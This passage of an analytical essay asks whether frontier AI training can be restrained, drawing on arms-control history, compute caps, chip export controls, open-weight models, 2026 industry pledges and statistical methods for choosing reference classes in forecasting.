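| Verdict of Scharre and Lamberth | Failed in the First World War, largely succeeded in the Second | Failed | Failed |

Much the same powers fought in all three cases, and the victims of an attack could tell that it had happened, so the number of countries and the difficulty of detection explain little of the difference. It depended more on how clear the line was and how able countries were to keep to it.

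The bombing of civilians also suggests that usefulness alone doesn't determine which technologies spread. Scharre and Lamberth consider such bombing largely ineffective, since it didn't break morale in either country. Governments feared it and wanted to avoid it, but restraint still failed. In other cases, people have held back technologies that would benefit them.

Three cases are too few to show which factors matter most. Even with gas, several things changed between the wars. Troops had masks, governments had learned how little gas achieved, both sides could retaliate, and the new treaty had closed the loophole. Any of these could have been decisive.

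Scharre and Lamberth's summary table covers many more cases, with 44 entries ranging from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They give no verdict on three. Of the other 41, they rate six as failures, three as short-lived and three as agreements that later collapsed. The remaining 29 (71%) were still at least partly successful in 2022 or had served their purpose. Some have weakened since. New START has expired, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty against landmines because they fear Russia.

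The table includes three cases in which states held back without any agreement. During the First World War, for example, German soldiers stopped carrying saw-edged bayonets after reports that the enemy tortured and killed men caught with them. The United States and the Soviet Union also refrained from pursuing neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) conclude that a treaty's legal force has little to do with its success and that fear of retaliation matters far more. They cite evidence from the political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

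### Other lists of factors

Scharre and Lamberth built on earlier work by two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Watts names six features that affect whether states will accept limits on a weapon:

- how effective it is
- how new it is
- how widely armies have deployed it
- whether military doctors can treat the wounds with their usual methods
- how far it disrupts society or the balance of power
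- how notorious it has become with the public

States resist limits on weapons that are effective or already in wide use. A weapon's novelty can help or hinder efforts to restrict it. Powerful states often try to restrict disruptive weapons, but Watts thinks they rarely succeed.

Crootof's eight factors apply only to outright bans. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, and less likely if the weapon has proved useful in war or is the only way to achieve a goal. A narrow, clear ban helps, and so does an earlier treaty on the same weapon, unless new technology has since made the weapon more useful. Public campaigns have some influence. The last factor is how many countries support the ban, and which ones. The convention on cluster munitions shows why it matters which countries join. Wan and colleagues count 111 states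 that signed it, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons.

Watts and Crootof agree that effectiveness probably matters most. This could bring back Drago's problem, because a scholar who knows that a ban failed may rate the weapon as more effective. Some of the other factors are less prone to this problem. For example, anyone can read a draft treaty and judge whether its line is clear before a war tests it.

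In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed two factors that affect whether governments can agree to limit a technology with both military and civilian uses. One is how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, and the other is how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to examine a lot to catch cheating, and when the technology is widely used, those inspections expose many commercial and military secrets. Agreement is hardest when both are true, because inspections thorough enough to be convincing would reveal more than governments can tolerate.

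The naval treaty of 1922 was an easy case by this standard. It limited the number and size of large warships, which nobody could mistake for merchant ships or build in secret, and it needed no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial counterexample. Factories all over the world make poisonous chemicals for ordinary products, yet governments agreed in 1993 to let inspectors in. Most of them no longer wanted chemical weapons by then, so they may have had little to hide. Low military value can apparently offset some of the difficulty of inspection.

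### What a collection of treaties can't show

Wan and colleagues (2026) sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how strict their oversight is. In the strictest group, an independent body can verify what governments report. In others, governments report on themselves and nobody checks, or they can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight.

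Governments concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and only two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. Wan and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss of trust between rivals. Part of the reason may also be that governments had already dealt with the most urgent weapons of the Cold War.

A treaty can succeed without oversight. Scharre and Lamberth rate the bans on expanding bullets and on the use of gas as largely successful, though neither has inspectors. Inspectors may be unnecessary when governments can see for themselves whether others comply, or when they have little desire to cheat.

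Neither the 128 treaties nor the 71% from Scharre and Lamberth's table is a reliable base rate for restraint. A list of treaties includes only negotiations that succeeded. It leaves out the Baruch Plan, the failed talks on radiological weapons, and the attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which major powers blocked in 2001. It also leaves out weapons that nobody tried to limit and those that states gave up without signing anything. Scharre and Lamberth's table includes some failures and unwritten understandings, but it covers only cases in which somebody attempted control, and they stress that states usually compete without any controls.

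A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of cases matters. Suppose governments open 100 sets of talks, conclude 40 treaties and keep 30 of them. A researcher who studies the treaties will find that restraint worked 75% of the time, while one who studies the talks will find 30%. Adding 50 dangerous weapons that armies adopted without any talks lowers the rate to 30 in 150, or 20%. Adding another 20 that armies quietly gave up without talks raises it to 50 in 170, or 29%. A researcher who knows only about the treaties, and which ones governments kept, can calculate only the first of these figures.

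Researchers also can't easily learn whether inspections work by comparing treaties with and without them, because governments tend to insist on inspections for the weapons they most fear a rival will hide. A treaty without inspections may outlast one with them because fewer governments want the weapon it covers.

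## Whether the forecast is about all AI or only the most capable systems

The success rate for restraint depends on whether a forecaster counts treaties or talks, and the choice of what to count as AI matters just as much. The term covers spam filters and translation apps as well as a few systems that only very rich companies can afford to build. People who call AI unstoppable often mean the whole field, while people who want to stop it usually mean only the next, most capable systems.

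Both groups can be right. Nobody stopped electricity from spreading, yet American companies almost stopped building nuclear reactors, which are one way of generating it. A forecaster in 1970 who treated reactors as part of electrification would have been badly wrong about how many would be built.

AI as a whole resembles electricity. Businesses in every industry use it, and a student with a laptop can train a simple model. Training a frontier system is more like a large industrial project. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in its list of findings, *Our latest work*, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

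Frontier systems have no record of success or failure, because governments have yet to try stopping their own companies from training them. So although these systems are a subgroup of AI, a forecaster can't simply use the narrower group, as in milder reference class problems. The forecaster has to use a rate from outside AI, and the rates for reactors, bombs and spinning machines all differ.

Some arguments remain even after separating forecasts about all AI from forecasts about the most capable systems. Mechanize's founders think that AI able to replace all workers is inevitable, and such AI would come from the frontier. They compare it to electricity because it would be useful almost everywhere. Supporters of restraint focus on another feature of the same frontier systems, that so few people can build them, and compare them to a bomb or a reactor.

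### A ban on industrialisation and a ban on submarines

Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on all military AI to a pledge by late nineteenth-century governments to fight without any product of industry. No government could have kept such a pledge, and nobody could have said what it covered, such as whether an army could move troops on a civilian railway or merchant steamship. The scope of an AI ban would also be unclear, because people disagree about which software counts as AI. Much military AI also has little to do with weapons, such as software that predicts when a vehicle will need repairs.

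Governments of that period tried to limit particular products of industry, including submarines, aircraft, poison gas and exploding bullets, and they sometimes succeeded. When they failed, it was because of how the weapons worked in war, not because they couldn't define a submarine or because civilians went on using engines and chemicals. Scharre and Lamberth think complete bans on military submarines and aircraft might have worked better than rules about how to use them.

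Some forms of a general-purpose technology can be controlled. Chemistry was useful almost everywhere, but armies still mostly kept poison gas off the battlefields of the Second World War.

The comparison with poison gas fits frontier AI less well. A gas shell has one use, so an army could give it up and still use chemistry for other purposes. Few developers build frontier models, but people can use them for almost anything, so nearly every industry would lose something if they were given up. How much it would lose depends on what the remaining, less capable AI can do.

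### Aguirre's proposal to keep tools

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that people could give up the most dangerous AI and keep most of the benefits. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, defines the dangerous kind by three properties:

- *Autonomy* is the ability to act independently.
- *Generality* is the range of tasks a system can handle.
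- *Intelligence* is how well it does mental work.

Aguirre wants governments to prevent companies from building AI that combines intelligence, generality and autonomy at or above the level of the most capable people. Companies could still build what he calls "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. A chess program, for example, plays better than any person but can do nothing else, and a chatbot that waits for instructions is general but not very autonomous. He expects Tool AI to transform medicine, speed up science and improve education.

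Aguirre proposes four measures. Developers would have to measure and report the computing power they use. Governments would cap the computing power for training a model and for running it, partly through security features in the chips. A company that combined the three properties anyway would be liable for any harm, even if it had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would get some protection from such claims. Developers of the most capable systems would have to guarantee safety before building them, and other developers would face lighter rules.

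Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, agrees that narrower or less independent systems might offer many of the same benefits. But he guesses that people would have to give up more than Aguirre hopes, and warns supporters of restraint not to play down that loss.

There is good reason to share his doubt, because a tool needs someone to operate it. If doctors must approve every step, a hospital can get only as much work from its AI as the doctors have time to check. Aguirre himself writes that AI companies could gain a large share of the world's $100 trillion yearly output by replacing workers. They would gain much less of it by selling tools that still need workers.

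AI tools might therefore be a good substitute for a patient who wants a new drug but a poor one for the company that has to hold back from building more capable systems. The opposite was true of nuclear power, because coal was a good substitute for the power companies but a poor one for the people who breathed its smoke. If restraint depends mainly on what the builders lose, Aguirre's proposal is harder to achieve than the American retreat from reactors was.

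Companies may still be able to forgo AI that matches human employees. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that led its own index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. But AI systems that act independently are spreading. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future, if they run on cheap models. People will probably resist limits on these agents more once they depend on them, as with weapons that armies have already deployed.

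### Frontier AI and the historical factors

The factors that mattered in earlier attempts at restraint give different answers for AI as a whole and for frontier training.

| Factor | AI as a whole | Training frontier systems |
|---|---|---|
| Value to those who would hold back | High for most businesses | Very high for a few companies and governments |
| Substitutes | Poor, since much ordinary software now includes AI | Fair for many users, who could keep existing models, but poor for developers |
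| Number of builders | Too many to count | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China |
| Checking | Hopeless without searching ordinary computers | Feasible for large data centres, much harder for research |
| Clear line | None | A limit on computing power, which governments would have to keep lowering |

The evidence of AI's value makes restraint much less likely. In a single quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent more than 20 times the $433 million it spent on computing power in all of 2023. Investors would not pay for this unless they expected enormous profits.

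The same spending keeps the number of builders small, which makes restraint more feasible. Even large companies can't easily keep up. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia belonging to Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips, has only 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

### Computing power as a control point

Inspectors can learn little by looking at software. A missile with advanced AI may look just like one without it, and a government could show inspectors one version of a program and install another after they left. Scharre and Lamberth describe how Cold War negotiators dealt with a similar problem. It would have been hard to check which missiles carried nuclear warheads, so several treaties limited whole classes of missile, whatever they carried. A limit on AI chips would likewise apply regardless of what software the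 chips ran.

The supply of advanced chips depends on very few companies. Carlsmith names ASML, a Dutch firm that makes the machines for printing chips, and TSMC, which makes the chips in Taiwan. In 2020 the US government used this dependence to cut Huawei off from advanced chips for 5G phone networks. The factories were in Taiwan, but the US restricted what manufacturers could do with American equipment.

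In November 2026 the government extended its controls to remote access, in which a developer uses chips in another country's data centre without importing them. Controls like these can deny a foreign company computing power, but they are little evidence of whether a government would limit it for its own companies. American companies may still train whatever they can afford, just as British mill owners could use the machines that Parliament forbade them to export.

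Some chips also get past the export controls. Stewart reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. That would be enough for a serious project, though it is less than a third of what Anthropic spent on computing power and infrastructure in one quarter. Scharre and Lamberth warn that export controls can also push a country to develop its own industry. The Huawei data centre runs on Huawei's own chips, but Stewart says China is still more vulnerable than the United States if the chip supply is disrupted.

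Controlling research would be harder than controlling chips. Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, and although they need chips for their experiments, they don't need a conspicuous building for this work. Carlsmith thinks surveillance thorough enough to rule out secret research everywhere would be frightening in itself. He expects a large group of countries could use limits on computing power to prevent the most dangerous systems for a few years, perhaps somewhat longer, but doubts they could do so for decades.

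### Falling prices and open-weight models

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test) has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question. By their measure, AI is getting cheaper 54 times faster than electricity did in the century up to 1973.

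The exact rate at which prices fall is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on a mathematics contest to 1,000-fold on some other measures. Roodman and Bye find that prices drop fastest just after a capability first appears, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. One of their readers pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the fall.

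These figures measure the cost of running a model, so they don't prove that nobody can control frontier AI. OpenAI had to train the cheaper model before anyone could use it. Low prices bring in more customers, but they don't by themselves enable anyone new to train a frontier system. They may even make restraint easier for customers to accept, because last year's capabilities keep getting cheaper while developers wait.

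Open-weight models are a more serious problem for control because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the model without permission. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the most capable models.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it. Stewart describes China's AI industry as heavily open-weight, so American rules alone would not stop the release of such models.

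Someone who downloads a model avoids the cost of training it, so a limit on training can keep a dangerous capability scarce only until a developer publishes a model that has it. Such a limit is most useful before anyone has trained such a model, which fits Heninger's view that preventing an invention is easier than stopping its spread.

### How long the builders will stay few

The computing power needed to train a system to a given level of performance is also falling. Carlsmith cites an estimate that it has halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If the leading developers stopped and a rival with a tenth of their computing power continued in secret, the rival would catch up once the requirement fell to a tenth. That takes 3.3 halvings (the base-2 logarithm of 10), or about 27 months at the eight-month rate.

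| Rival's computing power, as a share of the leader's | If the requirement halves every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 7% (Huawei's data centre compared with SpaceX's) | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

The middle row is only an illustration, because it compares two data centres rather than two countries. Progress would also probably slow during a pause, since fewer people would be working on AI and they would have fewer chips for experiments, though AI that does research could speed it up again.

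If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a fixed cap on computing power would allow steadily more capable systems. To hold capability steady for four years, a government would have to halve its cap six times. Erdil and Besiroglu thought governments could limit training runs of more than about 10²⁷ calculations for some time. A cap that started there would fall 64-fold, to about 1.6 × 10²⁵. Many more organisations can afford a run of that size, so inspectors would have more sites to watch and more companies would object to the rule.

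The best historical comparison therefore changes over time. While only a few organisations can train a system, controlling it resembles controlling enriched uranium. Once many can reproduce it cheaply, controlling it is more like trying to stop spinning machines from leaving England. A forecast about "frontier AI" should specify whether it means the most capable systems at the time or a fixed level of capability. The most capable systems will probably stay expensive because developers keep spending more, but a fixed level of capability will get cheaper every year.

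### Promises and restraint in 2026

Governments and companies may be able to control frontier training and still choose not to. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories aren't asking anyone to slow down yet, and they explain that companies and countries are under intense pressure against slowing down alone. One signatory, Laura Weidinger, writes that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it, while Mechanize's founders draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same comparison.

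Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the pace at which they make AI more capable (Amodei, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, suggested that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which had started the latest debate, was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he also asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. The July letter gives a fair answer, which is that a company slowing down alone may fall behind.

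Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and that regulation can change what companies find profitable. He wants restraint but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

Karpf's doubt also applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the accord recommends industry-wide steps similar to one Anthropic has taken, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Letting evaluators in doesn't require a company to delay a model.

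In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. But he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked on the same day for strict limits. Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, where an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. By contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports parts of the proposed law but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

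Requests, proposals and promises are weak evidence of restraint because they require little until someone has to act on them. A delay that has already begun is better evidence. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main stage of training for its next model from November to January and used some of the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

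That is probably a real but small sacrifice. Anthropic still intends to train the model, and better security protects the company's own property as well as the public. Outsiders also have only the company's word for when training would otherwise have started.

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait that Amodei wants the law to impose on every developer. The difference suggests how much less restraint a company will accept alone than it says it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. Nobody can yet check whether Anthropic keeps this promise, because the wait begins only when it finishes its next frontier model.

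## How to choose a reference class

There is no track record of restraining frontier AI, so a forecaster has to take a success rate from other technologies. Philosophers, lawyers and forecasters have proposed several rules for choosing which cases to use. They designed most of these rules for questions with good statistics, such as a smoker's risk of death or the price of a house.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

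Reichenbach's rule is to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled" (quoted in Franklin, 2010, *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*). For the 60-year-old smoker, that means using the death rate for smokers of his age and sex.

A reference class narrowed to a single case can't support a reliable forecast. An American court came close to relying on such a class when it sentenced Charles Shonubi, who was caught at New York's Kennedy airport in December 1991 carrying 427.7 grams of heroin. His sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled, and the evidence showed that he had made at least seven earlier trips. *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) recounts that the court first multiplied the amount from the last trip by eight, which gives about 3.4 kilograms. That judgment was set aside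 for lack of "specific evidence", and the next estimate used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. Someone who argues that nobody will stop AI because nobody has so far is also extrapolating from a single case.

It is hard to say how many cases are enough. If people held back six of ten technologies, the rate of restraint is 60%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%. With 24 of 40, the interval would still run from about 45% to 74%.

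A bigger difficulty for AI is that there are several ways to widen the class. The narrowest class, AI that can do all human work, has no past members. A forecaster could widen it to software, to projects that only a few rich organisations can afford, or to technologies that governments want for their armies. None of these classes contains the others, so Reichenbach's rule doesn't rank them. Venn's example of the English consumptive has the same problem. The rule is a good reason to use figures for a more specific group, where they exist, instead of a rate for all technologies, but it doesn't determine whether that group should be general-purpose technologies or dangerous ones.

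### Kyburg's rules for conflicting classes

The philosopher Henry Kyburg published his first rules for choosing between reference classes in 1961 and revised them for decades. *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* (Kyburg, 2013) reduces them to three.

The first rule is close to Reichenbach's. If half the balls in a room are black, but 80% of the balls in one urn are black, then the probability that a ball from that urn is black is 80%.

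The second rule is to account for how someone picked the case. Suppose a room holds 100 balls, 50 of them black. Nine urns contain four black balls and one white ball each, and the tenth contains the other 55 balls, of which 14 are black. A ball picked at random from the whole room has a 50% chance of being black. But if someone first picks an urn at random and then a ball from it, the chance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 14/55, or about 74.5%.

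People debate restraining a technology when it looks both powerful and frightening, as AI does. The base rate for AI should therefore come from technologies that attracted attention for similar reasons, which excludes Grace's count of every machine anyone could make.

Kyburg's third rule is to prefer a larger sample to a smaller one that it contains. For the nuclear bomb, a forecaster should use all 31 countries that at least explored building one, not just the handful that Denis Healey could use in 1960.

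Kyburg also allowed for rates that are known only roughly. In *Computing Reference Classes* (2013), Ronald Loui explains that the narrower class is preferred unless its range contains the broader class's entire range. Suppose past attempts to restrain dangerous technologies succeeded 20% to 40% of the time. If the few attempts involving technologies that were also economically valuable give a range of 10% to 90%, that range is too vague to replace the broader figure. A range of 50% to 90% would replace it. This rule makes Reichenbach's requirement of reliability more precise.

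None of this helps when two classes overlap but neither contains the other, as with Venn's English consumptive and with AI. Kyburg's three rules then give no reason to prefer either class's figure. Kyburg (2013) concedes in *A Modification to Evidential Probability* that such conflicts have been a problem for his system.

That paper also gives an example of a choice that doesn't depend on resolving the conflict. A starving person finds berries that are red and soft, and the statistics for red berries and soft berries conflict on whether they are safe. The person should eat them anyway, because they would otherwise starve. Some decisions about AI may be similar. A government might want a register of large data centres whether restraint has a 5% or a 60% chance of success.

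*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) describes a method meant to avoid choosing a reference class. It treats every possible world that fits what a person knows as equally likely, then calculates the share of those worlds in which a claim is true. But the answer can depend on how the forecaster describes the possibilities, as it did with the cube factory.

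### Comparing classes statistically

The law professor Edward Cheng argues in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009) that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. He uses the example of predicting students' grades from their hours of study. A straight line may miss a real bend in the data. A very wiggly curve passes close to every point but follows random variation, which statisticians call *overfitting*, so it predicts the next student's grade badly. In the same way, a reference class that is too broad may miss a real pattern, and one that is too narrow may follow random variation.

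Statisticians have formulas for comparing models. One that Cheng recommends, according to Franklin, is the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC):

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of quantities the forecaster estimates from the data, and *L* is the probability the fitted model gives to what happened. A better fit lowers the score and each extra estimate raises it, so a lower score is better.

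The following illustration uses Suleyman's count of 24 general-purpose technologies and assumes that people held back none of them. It adds ten dangerous weapons and supposes that people held back six of them, a made-up figure.

If all 34 cases form one class, the success rate is 6/34, or about 18%. The fitted model gives each success that probability and each failure the remaining 82%. Multiplying the probabilities for all 34 cases gives an *L* of about 1 in 7.6 million, whose natural logarithm is −15.84. With one estimated rate, the AIC is 2 + 31.7, or about 33.7.

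With two classes, the rates are 0% and 60%. The model assigns the 24 failures a probability of 1, so *L* depends only on the weapons and rises to about 1 in 840. Because the forecaster has estimated two rates, the AIC is 4 + 13.5, or about 17.5.

Using two classes gives a much better (lower) score, but the score can't be used to decide which class AI belongs to, because AI has no outcome yet and so contributes nothing to *L*. For example, one side might sort the cases by whether the technology is general-purpose, and the other by whether it is dangerous. If none of the 24 counts as dangerous and none of the ten weapons as general-purpose, the two rules divide the past cases identically and differ only on AI, which is both general-purpose and dangerous.

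| How the forecaster sorts the 34 cases | *k* | ln *L* | AIC | Chance of holding back AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled class | 1 | −15.84 | 33.7 | 18% |
| By whether the technology is general-purpose | 2 | −6.73 | 17.5 | 0% |
| By whether the technology is dangerous | 2 | −6.73 | 17.5 | 60% |

To choose between the two rules, the forecaster needs technologies that were both general-purpose and dangerous. More examples like ploughs or poison gases would not help, because the two rules give the same result for each. Aircraft are one candidate, since governments tried to limit bombing from the air just as flying was becoming useful. Gene-splicing, which biologists paused in 1974, is another. A few cases of this kind would be more informative than a long list of technologies that resemble AI in only one way.

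Cheng accepts that nobody knows how to find the best model, but he thinks courts can manage without it because a jury only has to decide which side has proposed the better reference class. That is a reasonable standard for a lawsuit, which has to end. In a debate about AI, both sides may have proposed poor classes, and the better one could still produce a bad forecast.

Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2006) argue in *Bayes Not Bust* that AIC performs worse on small samples than the method they prefer, and 34 cases is a small sample. A standard correction for small samples adds less than half a point to each score here, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Franklin suggests *cross-validation* as another option, in which the forecaster leaves out a case and checks how well the others predict it, but that wouldn't break the tie either.

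### Choosing by causal features

Franklin thinks there is a simpler way to choose. The forecaster works out which features are relevant to the outcome, then uses the cases that share all of them with the new case. It was reasonable to think that being a Nigerian smuggler at Kennedy airport was relevant to how much heroin Shonubi carried, but his day job as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge probably wasn't.

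Franklin counts a feature as relevant if it is correlated with the outcome, but that test isn't strict enough for AI. In Suleyman's list, being general-purpose is perfectly correlated with spreading, but only because a selection effect kept out any technology that people had stopped. A forecaster should also be able to explain why a feature would make restraint easier or harder.

A technology's general usefulness could make restraint harder because many people would lose something by going without it, or because many firms would learn to build it. Frontier AI is useful almost everywhere, but few firms can build it, so the two causes need to be considered separately. Separating them doesn't produce a single reference class, but it lets the two sides argue more usefully about whether a technology's value or the number of its builders mattered more in past attempts at restraint.

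However, a researcher who matches technologies on many features soon runs out of cases. Ten yes-or-no features, such as "has a substitute" or "inspectors can see it", give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Thirty-four technologies can cover at most 34 of these, about 3%. If each feature were decided by a coin toss, more likely than not no two of the technologies would have the same combination.

When every technology has a different combination of features, some rule will fit any set of outcomes. A forecaster could invent the outcomes by tossing a coin 34 times and still find a rule that fits them all, if only by listing the combinations that succeeded. A more natural-looking rule, which gives points for each feature and sets a pass mark, could usually fit even random outcomes for the ten weapons. A perfect fit to a few dozen cases is therefore almost no evidence that the rule will work for AI.

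The class that shares all ten features with AI will probably be empty. Franklin falls back on wider classes that share only some of them. But there are ten ways to drop one feature and 45 ways to drop two, and each resulting class may give a different rate. The choice hardly matters if the rates are close, but Franklin calls the problem of combining conflicting rates "unsolved".

Research on civil wars shows that a set of plausible features may predict little, even with far more data. *Toward a New Generation of Conflict Prediction* (Ward, 2013) examines a well-known model in which many features are statistically significant. When a forecast counted as a warning only if it gave a country at least a 50% chance of civil war, the model caught two of 33 outbreaks. Lowering the threshold to 10% caught 18, but with 244 false alarms.

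Buchholz is more hopeful about deep neural networks because they can sometimes use a huge number of features without overfitting. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) disagree, because equally accurate networks often make different predictions about the same person. Either way, Buchholz's argument is about very large data sets, so it doesn't help with past attempts to restrain a technology, of which there will never be millions.

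### Structured analogies

People who reason from history often settle on one comparison and stop looking. When American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, they relied on the Welsh port of Milford Haven as the most similar site. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

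Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tell this story to explain why forecasters need a procedure. They ask several experts, preferably at least five, to list as many cases similar to the new one as they can. Each expert writes down how each case resembles and differs from the new one, rates its similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the new case's possible outcomes. An administrator then uses a rule chosen in advance to derive a forecast. In their study, the rule was to forecast the outcome of the case the expert had rated most similar.

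Green and Armstrong tested this on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that the experts wouldn't recognise them. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. For each conflict, the experts chose from a list of three to six possible outcomes.

| Method | Correct forecasts, averaged over the eight conflicts |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
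| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The administrator's rule was also more accurate than the experts' own forecasts after the exercise, which were right 42% of the time. In 22 forecasts, the experts contradicted their own analogies. They were right in 25% of these, while the rule would have been right in 45%.

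This is encouraging, but the study covered only eight conflicts, and the 60% comes from just 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the methods at random. Experts who can recall several cases from their own experience may also know more about the subject, so the analogies may not account for all of the improvement. The method did much better than unaided judgement in the dispute over the dam (92% against 50%) but worse in the nurses' dispute (57% against 73%).

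A later test found a smaller benefit. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014), Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues asked experts to predict the results of two government schemes, one that subsidised laptops for students and one that taught parents about internet safety. A simpler version of structured analogies, in which the experts made the final forecast themselves, improved accuracy by 8.4% over unaided judgement. Experts who compared analogies in a meeting improved accuracy by 54.4%, but there was only one such group, of five people. Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration.

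For AI, the method suits questions that resemble those in the tests. A forecaster could ask whether the United States and China will agree to limit training runs by a certain date, and put the question to people who have negotiated arms treaties, inspected nuclear plants or taken part in scientific moratoriums. They would know details that a list of famous technologies leaves out, such as what nearly made past talks fail.

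Rating past cases by their similarity to AI works much less well for the broader question of whether people can control AI, since nobody has direct experience of anything close. The ratings would also revive the dispute over which technologies AI resembles. Mechanize's founders would presumably give electricity a high score, while Bill Joy would give biological weapons a high score. But both sides would at least have to consider several cases and write down the differences, which neither usually does.

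### Many predictions and one prediction

Roth and Tolbert prove that data can settle many disagreements between forecasters who make predictions about large numbers of people. Suppose two insurers have models that match the death rates for men, for smokers and for every other group the insurers have checked, but give different predictions for many individuals. Roth and Tolbert treat the people whose predictions differ as a new reference class.

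Suppose the first model gives 1,000 of these customers an average risk of 10%, and the second gives them 20%. If 180 of them die, the first model was badly wrong about this group, and the insurer can correct it. No death rate is close to both 10% and 20%, so at least one model has to change. Each correction reduces that model's average squared error. Since this error can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop, and by then the two models nearly agree about nearly everyone.

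The amount of data needed is manageable. Roth and Tolbert calculate that, with two reasonably good models to start from, about 34,000 records would be enough to bring the models' predictions within five percentage points of each other for 95% of people, allowing a 5% chance that the procedure fails.

Their proof doesn't cover a prediction about one person. If the models give a man risks of 10% and 20% and he dies, his death refutes neither number, because both allowed for it. Statistical tools can find and correct errors in averages over large groups, but a single outcome doesn't provide such an average.

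Whether people can control AI is a single case in this sense. Many companies and countries are involved, but they use the same chips, read the same research and watch their rivals, so their decisions aren't separate trials. If one developer releases a dangerous system that others can copy, restraint by the rest may not matter. If one forecaster gives restraint a 5% chance of succeeding and another gives it 60%, failure would fit both forecasts. Success would count strongly against the first forecast, but it would come too late for anyone who had to choose between the two.

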